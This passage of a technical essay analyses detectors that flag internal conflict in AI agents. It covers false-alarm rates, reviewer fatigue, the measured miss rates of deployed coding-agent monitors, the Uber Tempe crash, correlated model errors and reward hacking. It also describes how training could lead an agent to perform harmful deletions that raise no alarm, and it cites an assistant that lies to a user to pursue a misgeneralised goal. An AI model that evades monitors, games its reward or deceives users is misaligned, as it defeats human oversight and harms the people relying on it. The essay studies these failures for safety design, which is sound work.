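The cars' requests were about uncertainty, not opposed objectives, but alarms about internal conflict could also arrive together. For example, thousands of copies of one agent might meet the same conflict after a software update. A single alarm can also pause more than one agent. In *Research-Native by Construction*, when an agent working for another agent pauses, the agent that started it pauses too.

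Engineers therefore need to choose in advance what the agent will do if nobody answers. The disk-space agent can leave the backups alone while the disk still has room. If the disk is about to fill up and crash a hospital's records system, a reversible step such as moving some files to another disk is probably safer than waiting. An agent that is halfway through moving a database should finish or reverse the move before it halts, because a partly moved database may be unusable. Checking the whole plan for conflict before the move begins would make a halt partway through less likely.

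## What false alarms cost

A detector that rarely flags a harmless action can still interrupt most harmless tasks. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, as the strict threshold in the earlier example does, and the agent halts at every alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance of completing a harmless task of 200 actions without a halt is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. The agent would halt at least once in the other 63% of such tasks.

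### How alarms add up

The chance of at least one halt rises quickly with the length of the task:

| False-alarm rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

To keep halts to 5% of harmless 200-step tasks, the detector could wrongly flag only about one action in 3,900. The delay from each halt depends on whether a reviewer is available. A reviewer at their desk might clear it in ten minutes, but an agent that halts at 1 a.m. during an overnight job may sit idle until morning.

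In practice, false alarms probably aren't independent, because an agent's consecutive actions tend to be similar. If the server agent is clearing out a folder and the first deletion causes a false alarm, the next nine may too. Suppose false alarms always come in runs of ten and the average rate is still 0.5%. A run then starts at only one step in 2,000, so about 10% of 200-step tasks contain one, compared with 63% that have at least one false alarm when alarms are independent. More tasks finish without interruption, but those with a run halt ten times each.

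A reviewer could reduce those ten halts to one by approving all the deletions as a group, but might approve a dangerous one that way. Engineers should therefore measure how many tasks a detector interrupts and how often it interrupts each one, as well as its false-alarm rate per action.

### An alarm that stays on

In an extreme case of clustering, the alarm starts and never stops. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tried to decide when to interrupt coding agents by modelling their emotions. A program used eight fixed rules to update scores for frustration, confusion and other emotions based on an agent's visible behaviour, such as its errors. It raised an alarm when, for example, frustration reached 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

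Modgil replayed five recorded runs in which an agent fixed bugs in real software, each 28 to 59 actions long. In every run, modelled frustration passed the threshold between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it until the end. The program's three alarms fired on 39–83% of actions, depending on the alarm and the run.

The first version of the paper attributed the firing rates to the agents, saying they built up frustration faster than it faded and showed no sign of recovery. An erratum in the second version withdraws this explanation. None of the eight rules could lower frustration, so the program could not register a recovery, even though 21 of 218 steps contained language that suggested one. A fault in the replay also set the time between actions to zero, so frustration never faded. The firing rates are correct for this program, but they aren't evidence about how agents behave.

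In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) then made frustration fade as intended, halving every 150 seconds, and replayed 20 runs with different gaps between actions. With gaps of a second or less, the frustration alarm still stayed on once it had started. With gaps of a minute or more, it almost never started. A real agent loop using a small, fast model had a median gap of 1.5 seconds, close to the range where the alarm stays on. The same monitor could therefore be useless both on a fast agent, where the alarm stays on, and on a slow one, where it almost never starts. A conflict score that accumulates over several actions would have this problem too if it faded with elapsed time. In Modgil's tests, a score that faded by a fixed amount per action gave the same alarms at every speed.

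Modgil also tried an alarm that fires only when frustration rises past 0.7 and can't fire again until frustration drops below 0.5. With gaps of a second or less, this alarm fired once per run, compared with a median of 18 times for the original. But if a reviewer dismisses a safety detector's first alarm, a dangerous action that follows while the score is still high won't raise another.

### Who decides that an alarm was false

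Modgil asked three trained annotators to mark where the agents should have been interrupted in one run of 56 actions. Using the same written instructions, they flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.047. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

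One run and three people are enough to show that agreement can be poor, but too small a sample to show how poor it usually is. The task was also hard to explain. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, so Modgil discarded those labels, clarified the instructions and asked for new ones.

If disagreement like this is common, it will affect both the training and the testing of detectors. A detector that learned to reproduce the third annotator's 15 alarms exactly would raise 12 false alarms by the first annotator's labels and 15 by the second's. A developer who relied on one person's labels would teach the detector that person's labelling habits, and its measured false-alarm rate would depend on who labelled the test data.

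Modgil suggests collecting labels from many people and training on the share who would interrupt, instead of looking for a single right answer. For an internal-conflict detector, it would also help to ask annotators a narrower question. Modgil's annotators had to spot wasted effort and confusion as well as destructive actions. People may agree more about whether deleting a folder would destroy the only copy of something, and engineers can often check this directly.

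### Error rates of monitors in use

Companies that sell coding agents have published some error rates for external monitors, which use a separate model to judge what the agent is about to do. These rates show what a deployed alarm can achieve, but they don't measure how well a conflict detector would work, because external monitors don't compare evaluations inside the agent.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In its auto mode, a second model checks actions that could do damage, while low-risk ones such as reading a file skip the check. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic's *How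 we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed dangers in 52 real cases where the agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed dangers in 1,000 staged data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but missed more dangers. The 17% miss rate is based on only about 9 misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

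Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce at least one false alarm in 55% of tasks with 200 checked actions, if alarms were independent. Anthropic makes this bearable by telling a blocked agent the reason and letting it look for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. The agent stops for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

False alarms can cluster here too, because a retry often resembles the action that was blocked. If each retry had a 50% chance of being blocked as well, three false alarms in a row would stop about 18% of 200-action tasks. If false alarms were independent, that would happen in only about one task in 80,000.

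Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a block, whether correct or a false alarm, in roughly 10% of its sessions. If each checked action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, sessions with only 26 checked actions would reach that rate from false alarms alone. So either most sessions had few checked actions, or the blocks were clustered in the same sessions.

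Error rates can be much higher on other kinds of work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios, which varied how much an action could affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of harmless actions and missed 81.0% of actions that went beyond the user's permission. Some kinds of action skip the check, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unpermitted actions that didn't skip it. These results suggest that error rates from routine work may not hold in unusual situations, though a stress test isn't a fair estimate of everyday performance.

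OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar monitor called Auto-review. According to Claw Times, it approved 99.1% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a user. In one sample of 720 requests, it rejected seven. The agent then found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped for the user in three. OpenAI measured the approval rate on requests that users had already approved, so a rejection is a false alarm only if the user was right to approve the request.

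OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action. OpenAI added it after pausing internal access to a long-running model whose failures earlier tests had missed. The post's summary gives no error rates. The most useful figure for such a monitor would be the share of harmless tasks it interrupts, because that already reflects task length and the clustering of false alarms.

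### Reviewers who stop paying attention

False alarms also make people worse at handling real ones. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

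Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is good evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but it has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who saw the prompt late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early, and fatigue may explain only part of the decline.

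Permission prompts are also more routine than a detector's alarms should be. But with the loose threshold in the earlier example, more than 98% of alarms are false, so reviewing them would be similar to answering permission prompts. If a detector flagged 90% of dangerous actions and its reviewers stopped only 13.6% of those, about 12% of dangerous actions would be stopped. With reviewers this inattentive, a pause would be worthwhile under the cost rule only when the probability of danger reached about 4.7%, up from 0.66%.

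Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may just prefer a different plan, so this doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that they pay more attention when they have a real choice. Reviewers may therefore pay more attention to an alarm that shows two options and the tradeoffs of each than to a request to approve a command.

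### Pressure to loosen the detector

Byrnes warns that programmers will keep making a paralysed agent less cautious, and the same warning applies to a detector's threshold. They will stop when the agent becomes productive, and there is no reason to expect it to still be safe at that point.

Suppose a company in the earlier bell-curve example starts with the strict threshold of 0.46 but will accept halts in only 5% of its harmless 200-step tasks. It would have to raise the threshold to about 0.55, which would cut the share of dangers caught from 62% to 28%. The company would notice immediately that its agents were halting less often, but it might not notice the extra missed dangers for months.

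Byrnes was willing to tolerate occasional paralysis where nothing is urgent. This is easier to accept in a research project than in a product whose users can turn the safeguard off.

Many Claude Code users have loosened or switched off its permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Across all users, 62% had either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Users would be similarly tempted to avoid a conflict detector's pauses, although these were routine prompts. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules that let commands run without a prompt, which makes it harder to loosen by accident, but users can still leave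 it.

False alarms can also push developers to withdraw a safety measure. Vaughan (2026), writing on a personal blog, describes a July 2026 update to the instructions for Codex's reviewer, which OpenAI intended to catch more of the dangerous operations. The reviewer then began to flag ordinary work as attacks, for example treating uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. By Vaughan's account, OpenAI withdrew the whole update. This doesn't show that the restored version was unsafe, but OpenAI would also have lost the ability to catch any dangers that only the new version detected.

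### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safeguard that engineers had weakened because of false alarms. The crash happened on the evening of 18 March in Tempe, Arizona, as a woman pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the car's software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
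|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

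Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never identified her as crossing the road. This was perceptual inconsistency, a form of confusion, rather than a conflict between objectives. A monitor that counted the changes could have raised an alarm more than a second before the software detected an emergency. Whether such a monitor would have been practical depends on how often classifications also changed for harmless objects.

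The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second. Uber told investigators that it added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

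The crash had other causes besides the delay. By the time the software detected the emergency, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It accepted that a short delay can be technically reasonable in a system under development, but judged that Uber's delay, combined with its decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, reduced safety.

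Byrnes excluded urgent cases when he defended occasional paralysis, and a car in traffic is one, because needless braking and late braking can both injure someone. Uber's design relied on a person to step in during the delay, but the NTSB cites research showing that people are more likely to miss a system's failures when it seldom fails. Reducing false alarms may therefore not be enough to keep reviewers alert. To check whether reviewers still catch dangerous actions, engineers could occasionally stage one, as Anthropic did with its testers.

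After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages while watching for side effects, then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at up to 25 miles per hour instead of 45, so this doesn't prove the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. In the company's simulation of the crash, the updated software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

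## Dangers that cause no disagreement

Lowering the threshold helps only if dangerous actions produce some conflict. When every component rates a harmful action favourably, the conflict score is zero, and a threshold low enough to flag that action would flag everything. Suppose the server agent is about to delete a folder that the company needs. The detector would raise no alarm in any of these cases:

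- The components share an error. The components for the task and for avoiding harm both rely on an old inventory that lists a second copy, so both approve.
- The agent has learned the wrong goal. During training, every folder named "backup" was redundant and deleting it earned a reward, so all the components learned to favour deleting such folders.
- No component represents the harm. A court has ordered the company to keep the folder, but the components track only disk space and whether anyone can recover the data.

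### Programs that failed together

Engineers compared separately built systems long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification, and the versions run side by side so that a mismatch exposes a fault. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways turned signals red when the outputs of its two programs differed. Both systems worked as disagreement alarms, but the programs in each pair had the same task, so a mismatch meant a fault, not a conflict between objectives.

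The method's expected benefit depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each first passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran them all on the same million random cases and checked the results against a well-tested reference program.

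Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. One program failed on 323 cases, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. The counts don't show whether programs that failed together gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs might still have exposed some of the failures.

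About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the arithmetic had limited precision. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later study of the same programs, found that even apparently different mistakes could cause failures on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult at several points in the problem. Two components that learn in different ways could therefore still fail on the same inputs.

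The experiment covered one small program. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton showing that several versions can still improve reliability even when their failures aren't independent. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

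### How correlation hides errors

Suppose two components each judge whether actions are harmful, and each is wrong about a share *e* of them. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Both components are wrong about a share e² + ρe(1 − e) of actions. When one component is wrong, the chance that the other is right, and so disagrees with it, is therefore

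(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

If each component is wrong about 5% of actions, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Errors that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.75 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

An engineer who assumed that the parts' errors were independent would expect the detector to miss one error in 20. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the detector would miss more than half of them.

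Language models' errors are often strongly correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three companies' models on forecasting questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

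The formula assumes only two possible answers. With more, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens in the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Comparing their answers would therefore expose 40% of their joint errors instead of 67%. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

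More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies agreement of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points, so choosing a second model from a different company would reduce agreement only slightly on that leaderboard.

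Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers calculated

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. If those would agree 60% of the time and the real models agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the higher κ tended to be.

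The researchers also had models judge one another's answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A second model that reviews an agent's plans may therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself. Both 2025 studies measured agreement on multiple-choice questions, which are more about facts than objectives, so they don't show how often a model's evaluations of harm and of task progress would contain the same error.

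Disagreement can still be very informative if engineers don't reduce it to a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. An alarm that fired whenever any model dissented would therefore have caught about 90% of the majority's errors. It would also have fired whenever one weak model was wrong, which could be very often with 15 models.

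### Reward models with the same blind spot

Researchers ran into the same problem when they used ensembles of reward models to train language models. A language model trained to maximise a reward model's score may learn to exploit that reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble should make this harder, because an output would have to get mistakenly high scores from several reward models at once.

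Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles helped but did not solve the problem. A language model trained for helpfulness with an ensemble of five reward models came to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when models were trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when models were trained for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward when members disagreed, but this can't correct a mistake that every member makes.

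Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the outputs so far from the preference data that all the reward models were wrong in the same way. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later researchers made ensembles more efficient and emphasised diversity in the reward signals. All of these ensembles estimate a single objective, so a lack of disagreement on a bad output reflects a shared error about that objective, not agreement between separate objectives.

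### An agent that pursues the wrong goal

An agent can also competently and consistently pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the unintended goal produced the right behaviour in training and leads to the wrong behaviour only in new situations. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has learned to schedule its user's meetings in restaurants. When an infectious disease makes meeting there dangerous, the assistant lies about how well a vaccine works so that the user will still go. If all the assistant's components had learned the same goal, there would be no disagreement among them to detect.

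*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would ask for help in time. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which it has to reach a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept going. Whenever a trigger fired, a second agent trained on the test levels chose the next action.

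Five triggers measured the agent's uncertainty about what to do, for example by checking whether the probability of its most likely action was unusually low. With each of them, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help. But it asked for help mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself.

A sixth trigger made the agent ask for help when its activations were unusual. According to the abstract, methods based on the agent's internal state led to requests only after mistakes had occurred. This is true of the five uncertainty triggers, but the sixth led to requests throughout the level. Trinh and colleagues found no connection between those requests and the coin. Asking at random equally often worked about as well as the sixth trigger and clearly better than the other five, probably because random requests also came early enough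 to help.

To find out what a good trigger could achieve, the researchers trained two more triggers directly on the test levels. The one that received the screen image produced requests for help in 11.4% of time steps with a coin present and never without one. The one that received the agent's activations produced fewer requests with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. This suggests that the activations contained no usable information about the coin, since running right had always been enough to earn the reward. A probe trained to find the coin in the activations would have tested this more directly.

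These triggers measured uncertainty or unfamiliarity rather than conflict between evaluations. If the activations do not represent the coin, no component that reads only those activations could rate leaving it behind as bad. Language models are probably less limited in this way, because they learn from text that describes most ordinary harms. For instance, Anthropic's features for concealment and security risks were active during several dangerous actions. In language models, the more common problem may be that the information exists but none of the detector's components read it.

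A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 simulated environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. The researchers also trained help triggers directly on the test conditions, as in the CoinRun study. In 15 of the 19 environments, triggers that received observations of the environment did better than those that received only the agent's internal information. The experts were simulated, and the study again measured uncertainty rather than conflict.

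In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a robot's trigger for requesting help on how useful past human interventions were. The robot can then learn to ask even when it shows no uncertainty, but only if similar problems have come up before.

### Whether conflict lasts

A detector also depends on agents continuing to have internal conflicts as they become more capable. Byrnes's worry about learning from a single reward and Wentworth and David's argument about trading away vetoes both suggest that these conflicts might not last. If so, further training could leave a detector with little to measure.

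*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* proposes instead that inconsistent preferences may emerge naturally in agents and protect them from gaming their own goals. Its example is Bob, a vegan who also cares about being a good family member. Neither preference affects most of his decisions, and the two rarely conflict, but they do when his family cooks him chicken for Christmas. Whichever preference he overrides, guilt keeps it on his mind, and he may make up for it later by donating to an animal charity or being especially kind to his relatives.

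If agents work like this, conflict will last but be hard to find in testing. An agent could seem free of conflict until a situation activates both preferences. A losing preference could also influence later actions that show no conflict.

A comment on the essay gives a reason why such conflicts might not last. Someone with a hangover who wants to be productive has a motive to prevent future drinking, while the desire to drink is too short-term to motivate any effort to preserve it, so the long-term motive should eventually prevail. According to the same comment, however, many people keep partying for years, perhaps because short-term motives are hard to suppress and friends and advertising reinforce them.

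Both sides of this debate argue informally, and neither reports experiments. Anthropic's falling scores for internal conflict fit the view that training removes inconsistency, but they measure only what models write. An agent's design probably matters more than its capability, since a language model trained on one combined reward lacks the protection that separate rewards give. When a conflict disappears, the part that remains may be the harmful one. If an agent's wrong goal is long-term and its caution is only a momentary reaction, the argument about drinking suggests that the agent would lose its caution.

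### When training penalises alarms

Developers might speed this up by accident. Suppose they lower the server agent's reward by 0.8 each time the detector raises an alarm:

| Behaviour | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more space | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Delete the records, with an alarm | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Delete the records, without an alarm | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With the penalty, the agent scores higher for asking than for a deletion that raises an alarm, as the developers intended. But it scores highest for a deletion that raises no alarm. Training could lead to such deletions if the harm component's rating of the deletion drifted upwards, or if the agent found a way to delete the records that the component did not recognise. In either case the alarms would stop, just as they would if the agent had become safe.

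Whether the penalty works depends on whether the agent first learns to ask or to silence the component. It may work if asking is much easier to learn. The risk is real, because experiments with reward models show that training can produce outputs that every evaluator wrongly approves.

Developers can create the same pressure without an explicit penalty, for example by releasing whichever version of an agent raises the fewest alarms. They should instead judge each version by how often it takes dangerous actions, using evidence that doesn't come from the detector. They could also keep some components out of training and use them only to check the finished agent.

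Byrnes added the condition that an AGI should like having the detector, so that it doesn't try to subvert it. He noted that this applies to every safety feature of a self-aware AGI. He imagined finding the idea of the detector in the AGI's world-model and keeping the reward prediction for that idea positive, but he wasn't sure how to do this. It would also be hard to verify that an agent with a wrong goal liked the detector, because the agent might favour it only as long as it didn't interfere with that goal.

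### Remedies and their limits

Training components differently can reduce the errors they share, but superficial differences do little. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from reward models that differed from the start of training than from ones that differed only in the final stage. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that two judges that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training had more correlated errors (0.36–0.39) than different models did on average (0.24). Using models from different families doesn't reliably reduce shared errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study, the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families. Engineers should therefore measure how often components fail together on labelled cases.

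Reducing the correlation also produces more alarms. With the 5% error rates above, independent components would disagree on about 9.5% of actions, and components with a correlation of 0.5 on about 4.8%. In both cases, if the agent follows one of the two components, that component would be right in half of the disagreements. Adding a less accurate component for variety makes the problem worse. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a similar problem with voting, where weaker but more varied models can outvote a strong one.

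Another remedy is to build a component solely to detect harm. Engineers would train it on different data from the rest of the agent and let it inspect the server directly, without relying on the agent's description or activations. Danesh and colleagues' results support this direct access. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers don't rely on redundancy alone, but also study how parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. For the server agent, this could mean adding a component that checks legal orders. Such components cover only the harms that someone has thought of, and one that flags nearly every action would be as useless as one that never flags any.

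Engineers can also run other monitors alongside the detector, but these help less if they miss the same dangers. Suppose the detector misses 40% of dangerous actions, as with the strict threshold, and an external monitor misses 17%, as Claude Code's did in Anthropic's test. If their misses were independent, about 7% of dangerous actions would get past both. If the misses had a correlation of 0.5, 16% would get past both, only slightly fewer than the monitor would miss alone.

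Some safeguards don't depend on anyone recognising the danger. If the server keeps every deleted folder for 30 days and the agent has no permission to change that, the company can recover its records even when every component and monitor approved the deletion. But keeping deleted folders would not help if the agent had emailed the records to a stranger.
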